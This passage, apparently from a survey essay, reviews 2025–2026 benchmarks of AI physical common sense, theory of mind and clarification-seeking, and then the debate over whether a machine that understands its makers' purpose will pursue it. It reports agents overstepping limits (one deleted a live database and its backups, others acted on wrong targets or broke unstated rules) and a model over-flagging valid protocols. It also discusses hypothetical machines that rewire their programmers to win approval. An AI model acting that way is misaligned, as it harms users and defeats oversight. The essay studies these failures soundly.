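The scores also depend on things other than physics. Better descriptions raised Sora 2's score from 15.7 to 26.5, largely because they stopped the camera from moving. Sora 2 itself had also changed. With the original descriptions and scoring, it got 42.8 in a single run in October 2025 and an average of 12.7 in April 2026. A published score may therefore be a poor guide to the product people are using a few months later. More encouragingly, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes tests in which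 Google's Veo 3 simulated buoyancy without specific training.

### Answering questions about a scene

A model that helps people also has to draw conclusions from what it sees. *TriPhysBench* (November 2026) tests whether models can combine seeing, knowing and reasoning about physics. Of the six models tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash got the most answers right, with a mean score of 0.50 out of 1.

*PhysBench* (Chow, Mao and colleagues, 2025) is an older and broader test of the same ability. It uses questions about images and videos to test whether models understand the properties of objects, the relationships between them, the scenes they are in and how they move. Chow and colleagues tested 75 models and concluded that the models' grasp of physical phenomena was extremely limited. There don't seem to be any published scores for models released in 2026. The highest score in a February 2026 listing,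 Wizwand's *Physical Perception on PhysBench*, is 64.4 for GPT-5, a model from 2025.

But people are not always much better than models. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to estimate quantities, such as the speed of a billiard ball in centimeters per second, given the ball's diameter. They checked each answer against ten error tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, so an answer off by 22% met six and scored 0.6. On a scale of 100, people averaged 55.6 and GPT-5.1 53.1.

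The two scores probably measure different abilities. When the researchers removed the video and left only the question, GPT-5.1 still scored 39.0, down from 56.1 on the same set, and Grok 4.1 fell only from 47.5 to 44.3. The models must have been answering many questions from what they already knew about typical speeds and sizes. That is a kind of common sense, but it fails when someone needs to look, such as when a car is moving unusually fast.

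### Research physics and kitchen physics

The same companies' models are excellent at formal physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3, and 46 without web access. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the specialists then found errors in their own solutions.

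This is very fast progress. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a leading model of late 2025, got the top score on another test of unpublished research problems with only 9.1%. Chandra and colleagues judge their own problems to be more advanced on average, but they note that errors in other benchmarks may have lowered the earlier scores.

One of the 50 problems concerns a fluid flowing over a flat plate. An agent is given the length of the plate, the speed of the fluid and a number describing how turbulent the flow is likely to be, and has to find the size of the disturbances at a certain height. It can do this by writing a program that simulates the flow. So GPT-6 Astra can apply the laws of physics to a well-stated problem, whatever else it may lack.

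Someone carrying two full cups of coffee toward a closed door has no such statement to work from. They have to notice that opening the door takes a free hand, that the door might swing toward them, and that coffee spills when a cup stops suddenly. The physics is easy, and people hardly ever calculate any of it. They need common sense to pick out these few facts from everything else in the room before they reach the door. GPT-6 Astra had up to eight hours for most of its problems, and somebody had already decided which quantities mattered.

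Chandra and colleagues make a similar point about physics research. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late, after physicists have built a theory, chosen a question and found a way to make it precise. In their experience, agents still need people for those earlier steps. GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, in which it had to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Most of the problems ran in the opposite direction. People often work back from an effect to its cause in everyday life, but the failure is weak evidence about that kind of reasoning, because the problem also involved a play on words and no other agent solved it.

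Formal knowledge can even lead models to wrong answers. When Li, Xiang and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about the acceleration of falling objects in videos, it often gave a value close to 9.8 meters per second squared, the standard value for gravity, even when the video implied a different one.

This evidence does not prove that GPT-6 Astra reasons poorly about everyday objects such as cups and doors. Nobody seems to have published its scores on IntPhys 2 or PhysBench. It may well do much better than the models of 2025, but its success in research physics is not a good reason to assume that it does.

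### Spotting an experiment that can't work

Checking a plan for an experiment falls between the two kinds of physics, because the plan is written down but nobody points out what is wrong with it. For *PHYSDOX* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote 683 protocols for measuring signals from the human body. A model must label each one as valid, having a minor issue, or having a fatal flaw. In one fatally flawed protocol, a radar is supposed to monitor a patient's breathing from behind a 5-millimeter aluminum plate, which would block the signal, but the rest of the protocol, including its filters and clinical references, looks professional.

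DeepSeek V4 Flash, using a vote over three attempts, scored highest of six models, with 53.0 on a measure that weights the three labels equally. Random guessing would score 30.5. A program that only looked for certain keywords scored 43.0, but its designers had tuned it using the answers.

Liu and colleagues sorted the fatal flaws into 12 types and, before testing the models, ranked the types by how implicit they were. A metal plate in front of a radar is an explicit flaw because the words "aluminum plate" are enough to raise suspicion. A signal too weak to stand out from the noise is an implicit flaw because the reader has to combine several details to notice it. Experts caught at least 92.6% of the flaws of every type. Models trailed the experts by an average of 24.2 percentage points on the six most explicit types and 49.6 points on the six most implicit.

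The size of that gap depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 caught 84% of all fatal flaws, while MiMo v2.5 Pro caught 36%. A model must also recognize when a protocol has no fatal flaw, just as CORE-100 showed that it must avoid needless caution. GPT-5.5 labeled so many protocols as fatal that its overall accuracy was 54.6%, slightly below the 55.2% it would have scored by labeling every protocol fatal. Its published figures imply that it correctly labeled at most 57 of the 306 protocols that had no fatal flaw.

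The paper gives an average false alarm rate of about 21% on valid protocols, but this is inconsistent with its other figures. For the runs that used a vote over three attempts, the published accuracies and catch rates imply an average of at least 40%. The models are therefore probably worse at approving valid protocols than Liu and colleagues suggest.

Two people examined 76 cases in which the best model missed a flaw. In 41, the model ignored the flaw. In the other 35, it mentioned the flaw but understated its seriousness, for example by calling an unusable sampling rate "suboptimal". Liu and colleagues blame scaffold bias, their term for a tendency to accept a plan because it has all the parts that a good plan would have. A professional format, like the short distance in the car wash question, is a cue that usually points to the right answer.

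Models did better when they didn't first have to detect that something was wrong. When Claude Opus 4.7 received only protocols with fatal flaws and had access to an automatic rule checker, it identified the right type of flaw 73% of the time. When it first had to detect that a flaw was fatal, its accuracy fell to 49%.

### Why everyday physics is harder

One common explanation is reporting bias, the difference between how often things happen and how often people mention them. People rarely mention that a cup stayed where they put it, but they do write about one that fell into a piano. A model that learns from text might therefore know less about ordinary events than about strange ones. Chow and colleagues favor a related explanation for the low scores on PhysBench, which is that the training data lacks physical knowledge.

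Video can help test this because it shows what nobody bothers to write down. Every video of a kitchen shows hundreds of objects that keep existing and don't pass through one another. If missing facts were the main problem, models trained on video should do well. V-JEPA's near-perfect score on simple scenes fits this prediction, but the low scores on IntPhys 2 don't. Reporting bias also does little to explain the failures on PHYSDOX, since engineering textbooks cover weak signals and noise at length. Models there seem to have trouble combining several known facts, as they did with CoCo's questions about tired football players. Reporting bias is probably real and may explain some gaps in what models know, but it can't be the main cause of these failures.

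Weak vision explains more of the results with video. On TriPhysBench, five of the six models scored lower on questions that depended on a measurement than on those that depended on knowledge, and the gap for Gemini 3.6 Flash was 17.4 points. On IntPhys 2, most language models got worse when they received more frames, even though the extra frames should have made the events easier to follow. Some also changed their answers between copies of a video that look identical to people.

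Yet models can read still pictures well enough to solve physics problems with them. On Feng, Zhao and colleagues' *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university problems, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.1% on a set with figures and 90.4% on a set without. So the weakness more likely comes from difficulty following movement over time than from poor vision in general. Better vision also wouldn't help with PHYSDOX or the car wash question, since neither involves pictures.

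It would help to test a model's vision separately from its grasp of physics. A researcher could show the model the silver ball passing through the brick, ask what the ball did, and only then ask whether that was possible. If the model answers that the ball bounced off the brick, it has a problem with vision. If it correctly describes the ball going through but says that this is possible, it has failed to apply the principle that one solid object can't pass through another.

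Some of the low scores may also be due to how researchers word their prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on IntPhys 2 when told to answer "yes" or "no" than when told to answer "1" or "0", and Qwen2.5-VL couldn't follow the instruction to answer "1" or "0". In QuantiPhy, telling models to work step by step cut GPT-5.1's score from 56.1 to 27.7 but raised GPT-5's from 34.2 to 53.7. Because prompts can change scores this much, a score from one prompt is a poor guide to what a model can do.

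But the format can't explain much of the models' poor performance on IntPhys 2. Bordes and colleagues tried several prompts and numbers of frames on each language model and reported the best result on their main set of videos, which was only 55.6%. The probes in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* didn't depend on prompts or answers, and they did only a little better. They did considerably better on simpler scenes, so the models' internal states do contain some information about what is physically possible, but much less of it is detectable in realistic scenes.

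## How well do models work out what a person wants when the request is incomplete?

A helper can carry a tray without spilling anything and still take away a plate that a guest meant to finish. Avoiding that mistake takes intuitive psychology, which psychologists also call theory of mind and were testing long before language models existed.

### What someone believes and what they will do

In the best-known test, the false-belief task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know about the move. Most children under about four point to the box, where the marble is.

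In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass tests of theory of mind, and suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. In the version published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. The strong form of Kosinski's claim "was quickly contested", according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The psychologist Tomer Ullman objected within weeks of the first version. He described a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and added that the bag was transparent, but GPT-3.5 still predicted that someone looking at it would believe it held chocolate.

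James Strachan and colleagues gave a wider set of tests to models and people in 2024. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs and indirect requests, but did worse at recognizing a faux pas. Follow-up questions suggested that it had usually worked out what the tactless speaker didn't know, but avoided committing to an answer.

Those models are out of date, and Sally's story has probably appeared in training data at least as often as the trophy and the suitcase. Researchers have since studied how models use a person's belief after identifying it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,147 two-sentence stories written with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions, in this case whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she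 will pay for the chips or report them, and whether, if she paid, that was reasonable.

The leading models answered the first question correctly more than 95% of the time. Most of them, including GPT-5, did at least 30% worse on the second. OpenAI's o1-preview did best on that question, at 84.1%. GPT-5 is newer than o1-preview and both reason before answering, so newer models don't necessarily do better at this. There don't seem to be any published SimpleToM scores for leading models released in 2026.

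Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, studied the gap in three small open models. Llama-3.1-8B correctly judged what the characters knew in 99.4% of cases, but correctly predicted what they would do in only 28.9%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model usually predicted that Mary would act as if she could see through the can. It may have learned this from fiction, where a writer who mentions moldy chips usually intends a character to find them.

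A reminder of what the character knew raised accuracy at predicting behavior from 28.9% to 63.2%, much as a hint about the funnel helped models that SaliTrap's requests had misled. Showing the model answered examples raised it to 66.0%, but lowered accuracy at judging whether the behavior was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. The models also did badly on DynToM, which follows characters whose feelings and intentions change from scene to scene. GPT-oss-20B got 13.0% right, about what it would get by guessing among seven or eight options.

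In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4o has a consistent model of how beliefs and desires cause actions. GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do also often disagreed with its inferences about what they had been thinking. An assistant needs both kinds of reasoning to infer a person's purpose from what they say and then predict how they would react to each way of carrying it out.

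### Finding a goal that nobody states

Some tests leave out the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of turn-based games in which nobody tells the player the rules or the objective. The player has to experiment to learn how the game responds and decide which state is worth reaching. On a preview in 2025, people scored 100% and the leading models 0%, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). On the full benchmark, released in March 2026, the leading models still scored under 1%.

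By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. The difference between Astra's two scores shows how much depends on the software around a model, but even the lower score is a very large gain in eight months and shows that models can now discover goals nobody has described to them.

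A game's goal, though, is easier to discover than a person's. The designer chose a single goal and made sure people could find it, and the game confirms success by moving on to the next level. A wrong guess wastes only a few moves. When a user asks an agent to free some disk space, the agent gets no signal if it deletes the wrong folder, and the user may not find out for months. Two users with identical disks may want opposite things done with their old photos, and nothing on the disks shows what each of them wants. A game also has no unwritten limits, so a player may as well break a vase if doing so loses no points. The agent's one advantage over the player is that it can ask the user what they want.

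Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether a model can infer goals that a person has left unstated. In their motivating example, a customer tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot instead pays at once from the checking account, which triggers overdraft fees. The experiment used 500 planning puzzles on tasks such as stacking blocks and directing satellites. The model was given the plan the person expected the machine to follow and an incomplete list of the person's goals. It had to name all the goals, including the missing ones.

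Qwen3.5-27B generally did best. On puzzles about planetary rovers, it found 75% of the hidden goals and got the complete list exactly right in 52% of cases. On the satellite puzzles, it found 55% of the hidden goals but got the complete list right in only 12% of cases. Missing even one goal can cause harm, as when a chatbot pays the rent on the right date but from the wrong account and causes an overdraft.

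None of the models asked a question unless told to, but this is weak evidence about their willingness to ask, since the prompt had told them to name the goals. When Sikes and Sreedharan had the models question a simulated user first, results improved greatly on some kinds of puzzle. The puzzles can't show much about common sense, because a program had chosen the goals at random. Knowing what people usually want was no help, so the models had to rely on the plan alone.

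### Taking pieces out of a request

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on practical work, such as transcribing audio, filtering bank transactions and setting the permissions on a shared folder. It used 48 tasks with complete instructions and six weaker versions of each. Each weaker version blurs or removes either the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do). Five models attempted all seven versions of each task three times in each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools, runs its commands and returns the results), for a total of 20,160 runs.

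A program checked whether the agent had completed the original task and obeyed the original rules, including rules the agent had never seen. Success required both. The last column shows how often agents asked the user for information or permission.

| What is wrong with the request | Completed (%) | Obeyed the rules (%) | Success (%) | Asked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
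| Goal unclear | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
| Context unclear | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints unclear | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

Averaged over the unclear and missing versions, gaps in the goal cut task completion by 57.2 percentage points. Gaps in the constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points but cut obedience to the rules by 73.0 points. With gaps in the context, agents used about 62% more text on average than with complete instructions, probably because they had to find and compare possible sources.

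The figures on constraints may not show a lack of common sense, because a person might well have done no better. In one task, the agent has to find three times for a meeting with a customer and draft the invitation. The complete request forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets", and the description of the packet tool warns that it exposes credentials. The incomplete version omits both the prohibition and the warning, and the request even tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material "that appears useful". An agent that follows this advice and opens the packet breaks the omitted rule.

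A new employee given the same request would very likely open the packet too. Huang and colleagues let the model that drafted the variants add this kind of encouragement, so the meeting task is probably not the only such case. All 2,880 runs with missing constraints failed, whatever the model or harness, which also suggests that nobody could have guessed the missing rules. There doesn't seem to be a human baseline to confirm this.

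The goals raise a similar problem. One task is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. When the goal is unclear, the request is for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the only correct answer is the line count, which hardly anyone would think of. When the goal is missing, the prompt names the file and lists some prohibitions but contains no request. The sensible response is to ask what the user wants, but nobody replied to the agents' questions, so an agent that asked and waited could not complete the task.

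So AM-Bench shows how much agents depend on written instructions, rather than how well they infer what people want. That is still useful, because many real workplaces have arbitrary rules that no outsider could guess. The last column has the most worrying figures. When a request contained no goal at all, agents asked for one in less than a third of runs. When constraints were missing, they asked in about one run in 20, presumably because nothing in the request looked incomplete.

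Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answering the agents' questions would have helped. They assigned each run that contained a question the same system's average result on the complete request. Success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing. An agent can't ask about a rule it has no reason to suspect, so anyone who delegates work to an agent should write down the prohibitions first, as Huang and colleagues recommend.

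GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when instructions were complete, but the lowest on average when they were incomplete. Results also varied between attempts. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best model on incomplete requests, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9% of them, but succeeded all three times on only 11.0%.

### Gaps that an agent could notice

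A fairer test would remove information that the task needs and leave some sign that it is missing. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *LHAW* with 285 incomplete versions of longer tasks. Deleting the ages from a request to find all users between 18 and 34 leaves a complete request to find all users. To filter out drafts like this, Pu and colleagues ran agents on each draft and used a language model to identify cases where the agents had correctly done a different task. AM-Bench's "suitable summary" might not have passed this check.

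Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% of the 100 incomplete versions of tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. It had succeeded on all of the complete originals. When it could ask a simulated user questions, its success rate rose to 78%. The drop from 100% to 47% is largely a result of how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept only originals that the strongest models could do, and half of the incomplete versions were ones on which agents had consistently failed. The gain from asking is more informative. It made up only 31 of the 53 percentage points lost, even though the simulated user had the missing text and would give it to any agent that asked about it.

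Without asking, Opus 4.5 succeeded 92% of the time when the request lacked background, such as what a term meant or which team "the team" was, but only 37% of the time when it lacked a constraint, such as a threshold or date range. The 92% figure is rough because only 12 of the 100 versions lacked background. But the difference makes sense, since an agent can often work out what a term means from general knowledge and the available files, while a threshold may be known only to the user.

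Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether agents stay within the intended scope when they maintain software systems. They cite an incident at the company PocketOS in which an agent working on a test system deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car rental firms that relied on it. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a project or silencing an alert. Each task keeps the same files and correct action across 32 wordings, which differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system.

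Five combinations of model and harness acted on the wrong thing, or did more than they should have, in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives 55.8% to 67.8%, but those are shares of only the runs in which the agent acted. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small OpenAI coding model, so the rates may not apply to the strongest agents of late 2026.

Most of the errors came from vague targets. When the instructions named the exact object, 67.9% of the agents' actions were correct and within scope. When the instructions used a phrase like "the old one" and several objects fitted it, only 8.6% were, and 75.1% affected the wrong object. Here too, nobody could reliably guess what was meant. But unlike with AM-Bench's hidden rules, an agent can discover that information is missing, because it will find several old branches if it looks at the project. The agents had the information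 they needed to tell that they were guessing, but they still acted in 36% to 81% of runs with instructions this vague.

### When a question is worth its cost

Asking every time is not the answer, because a person who has to approve every step might as well do the work. Decision theorists compare the cost of a question with the harm that the answer is likely to prevent. Let *c* be the cost of the question and *L* the loss from a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is *e*₀ without an answer and *e*₁ with one, the agent should ask when

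(*e*₀ − *e*₁) × *L* > *c*

Suppose a user says "delete the old branch" and two branches fit that description. The agent is 90% sure which one the user means. Asking would remove all doubt and take two minutes of the user's time, while restoring a wrongly deleted branch would take an hour. Guessing would lose 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the user could restore the branch in five minutes, guessing would lose only half a minute on average, and the agent should go ahead. If the target were a live database that would take a week, or about 10,000 minutes, to rebuild, even an agent that is 99% sure should ask, because guessing would lose about 100 minutes on average.

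If an answer would remove all doubt, the agent should ask whenever its chance of error exceeds *c*/*L*. This threshold is 1 in 30 for the branch that takes an hour to restore and 1 in 5,000 for the database, so an agent has to be more certain before it acts when the possible damage is greater.

Ji and colleagues found almost no sign that agents were more cautious when a mistake would spread further. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to a shared or live system. They asked more often as the target became vaguer, which gave them something specific to ask about, but they did not consistently ask more when the stakes rose.

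Agents do take the burden of asking into account when it is stated explicitly. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some runs that the user was waiting to answer questions, and in others that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. It asked most often, about once per run, when the missing information was essential and the user was waiting. It asked about once every five runs when it could do without the information and the user was busy. So at least one model weighs the need for information against the burden on the user roughly as the formula requires. The agents in UnderSpecBench may have ignored the stakes because their instructions only hinted at them.

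To use the formula, the agent must also estimate its own chance of error, and language models tend to be overconfident. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that a single confidence rating mixes two kinds of doubt. An agent shopping for "a shirt" may be unsure because the store has hundreds of similar shirts or because the user never gave a size, and only the missing size is a reason to ask. Matsnev had agents rate the completeness of the request separately from their confidence in the next step, and ask when the request seemed too incomplete. In a household simulation where half the requests were incomplete, this method scored 73% higher than a single confidence rating on a combined measure of whether agents asked when necessary and only when necessary.

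An agent can often look for the missing information instead of guessing or asking. For example, it may list the files in a folder and find only one spreadsheet, and then it doesn't need to ask which one the user meant. This is a reason not to ask every question at the start.

### How often and how late agents ask

In LHAW, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 81% to 97% of runs, depending on the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash asked in 50% of runs on MCP-Atlas and never on a set of programming tasks. On the programming tasks, asking questions raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of runs and gained nothing. But GPT-5.2 gained the least per question on the other two benchmarks, so many of its questions must have wasted the user's time.

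The harness can matter as much as the model. In AM-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for clarification in 47.3% of runs on incomplete requests in the NullClaw harness, but in only 3.0% in OpenClaw. Ji and colleagues found a smaller difference between harnesses and suspect that agents ask more when the harness has a ready-made tool for asking. If so, adding one would be an easy improvement, but nobody has isolated the tool's effect.

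*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines when a user's answer is most useful to an agent. An agent writing a quarterly report might spend 30 steps on a table before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. To measure the effect of such delays, Gulati and colleagues took 84 of LHAW's incomplete tasks and supplied the missing information at a fixed point in each run, whether or not the agent would have asked.

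| When the agent got the information (MCP-Atlas) | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The figures are the chance of at least one success in three attempts. Information about the goal lost most of its value between 10% and 30% of the way through a run. These runs were only 6 to 20 steps long, so the 10% point came right after the first or second step. Information about inputs, such as which file to use, helped less at first but lost its value more slowly, perhaps because agents found some of the files on their own.

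According to the paper's abstract, an answer that comes after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than no answer. Late answers are usually less useful, but the results don't show that they are consistently harmful. The table supports the abstract's claim for inputs, but for goals the difference is only 0.01. On the programming tasks, supplying a missing constraint 90% of the way through still raised the figure from 0.56 to 0.68.

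When left to themselves on simulated office work, the agents that asked questions did so late. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the timing results from MCP-Atlas, a different benchmark with shorter tasks, also apply here, most questions about goals came too late to help much. How often the models ask depends heavily on the setup. On LHAW's version of the same office benchmark, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs and Sonnet 4.5 in 79%.

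### Training models to ask

Developers mostly train models to answer, so it isn't surprising that models answer when they should ask. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) used a reinforcement learning method they call CIGAsk to change this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one of their examples, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, but a table lists different figures for 2018 and 2019.

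CIGAsk adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. The first is for useful questions:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

A frozen copy of the model supplies these probabilities. If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. A vague question that draws an uninformative reply produces almost no gain. The second reward adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous request, and subtracts 0.3 when it asks about a clear request or fails to ask about an ambiguous one. The model gets no bonus for answering a clear request without asking a question.

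Before reinforcement learning, the model never asked clarifying questions unless a prompt gave it that option. Afterward, on a test about financial tables, it asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. Its answers also improved from 0.581 to 0.795 on a scale of word overlap with the correct answer, where 1 is perfect. Prompting the model without reinforcement learning to choose between asking and answering worked much less well, as it asked for clarification on 32.9% of the ambiguous requests and 41.0% of the clear ones.

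Asking for clarification on a quarter of clear requests still produces many unnecessary questions, because only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. This may be acceptable in a chat, where a question takes seconds to answer, but less so for an agent that works overnight, when the user may not be there to reply.

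In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar reward to train a separate model to generate questions on behalf of an agent doing customer service tasks. Across five agents, the trained model raised success by 3.7% and added 0.3 steps on average. In a smaller comparison, an untrained model averaged 4.2 questions per task and slightly lowered success, from 15.4% to 14.9%, while the trained model averaged 1.3 questions and raised success to 17.8%. When the training instead rewarded questions that another language model judged to be good, success fell to 13.2%. These differences amount to only a few tasks, but they suggest that a question can look sensible without helping the agent.

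Deng and colleagues also had to make their simulated user less helpful during training. If it revealed the whole goal in reply to any question, the questioner could earn the reward without learning what to ask. The simulated users in all these experiments are also unrealistic because they know exactly what the request left out. A real user often leaves out a condition because it never came to mind, like the rescuer who doesn't think to rule out blowing up the building. An open question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" won't reveal it. The agent has to ask about the particular thing that could go wrong, which takes the common sense to think of it first.

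## If a system understands a purpose, will it pursue it?

An agent may recognize what could go wrong, such as losing the user's original files, and still go ahead. People argued about this kind of failure long before machines could understand requests so well. Some thought it would rarely occur in very capable machines, because a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what its makers meant.

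### Clever enough to know better

Loosemore (2014) gave the fullest version of this argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. In the story behind the title, people tell a machine to maximize human happiness, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Nobody can outwit the machine, yet it believes that benevolence might mean doing something violent to people against their will. Loosemore writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed such a plan, and that it is therefore odd to call the machine superintelligent.

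Bill Hibbard had made a similar objection in 2006. Yudkowsky had imagined a machine that learns to recognize smiling faces and fills the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiles. Hibbard replied that a machine able to control a galaxy could surely tell a tiny picture from a human face.

An obvious safeguard is code that makes the machine check its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky thought this a very good idea, but warned that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why a machine that is supposed to check before it acts would rewire anyone before checking. The answer depends on how the programmers write the safeguard. Loosemore seems to have had in mind a rule against acting without permission, which would forbid the rewiring, while Yudkowsky seems to have had in mind a score for the programmers' satisfaction,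 which would reward it.

Loosemore argues that the stories depend on a particular design, a machine that reasons with explicit statements and has a utility function (a formula that scores every state of the world). They also depend on what he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", which means that once the machine reaches a conclusion, it can't consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong. But a very intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it had to cut its searches short. Loosemore expects it to notice that this knowledge contradicts the doctrine and to redesign itself to take more of the context into account. He favors systems in which many small elements settle together on whatever satisfies the most constraints, so that no single badly written goal can control the system. He pointed out that about seven billion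 people were examples of this kind of system, while no human-level machine of the logical kind existed.

The argument is weak where it treats the dopamine drip as an error of reasoning. If the drip produces the highest happiness score, the machine's conclusion is correct. The programmers can explain that they meant something else, and the machine can believe them without finding a mistake in its calculation. Doubting its own reasoning would lead it to drop the plan only if its goals already gave some weight to what the programmers meant.

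Davis (2014) reviewed a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought future machines would be very good at manipulating people, but that it would be very hard to give them a sense of morality. Davis replied that a master manipulator needs to understand what people consider moral, because anyone who seems completely amoral is bad at winning people over. He saw no obvious technical obstacle to making a machine behave morally once it understands morality.

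Davis even suggested choosing some admirable people who are dead, so that the machine can't manipulate their opinions, and telling it to do nothing they would have seriously disapproved of. He meant this only as a minimum standard that would stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving anyone, and he granted that it would need an AI with very powerful understanding.

### Knowledge without a motive

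Loosemore had been making his case informally before the 2014 paper, and Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, answered it in 2013. People usually sum up his reply as "the genie knows what you mean but doesn't care." Bensinger argued that a superintelligent machine might understand its makers' intentions better than they do, but it will act on the utility function they wrote before it understood anything.

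The argument depends on programmers having to specify a goal before their program can understand what they mean. Bensinger imagines them building a fairly simple program that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than they are. The finished machine could tell them exactly what "be friendly" ought to mean, but they need to know at the start. So they write down something cruder, and the program gets better at pursuing that. When it understands what they should have written, it has no reason to switch, because switching would lower its score on the goal it already has. Telling the program in advance to adopt the right values once it understands them doesn't help, since the programmers would have to define "the right values" in code.

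MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* gave Davis a similar answer in 2015. A person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them, and a machine could likewise understand morality without adopting it. The reply also explains why developers might succeed with knowledge and fail with values. Anyone can see whether a program is improving at visual puzzles, but people disagree about ethics, so moral progress is harder to recognize. And a machine can have somewhat wrong values without being any less capable, whereas false beliefs tend to make it fail.

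Developers choose what training penalizes, so they can make bad conduct count against a model as much as a false belief does, but only when they notice the conduct. By contrast, if an engineering program has a false belief about steel, the bridge may fall down whether or not anyone was checking.

MIRI and Bensinger were right that understanding a purpose doesn't give a system a motive to pursue it. The rest of their case fits today's systems less well, because it assumes that programmers have to write the goal by hand before the machine understands language. MIRI objected, for example, that Davis's plan might require programmers to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code. Developers of language models work in nearly the opposite order. A model first learns to predict text, which gives it most of its knowledge of what people mean, and developers train its conduct afterward. They can now write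 Davis's instruction in plain English, and a good model will interpret it roughly as he intended. MIRI's other objection, that somebody has to make sure the machine follows the instruction honestly, still holds.

### What GPT-4 changed

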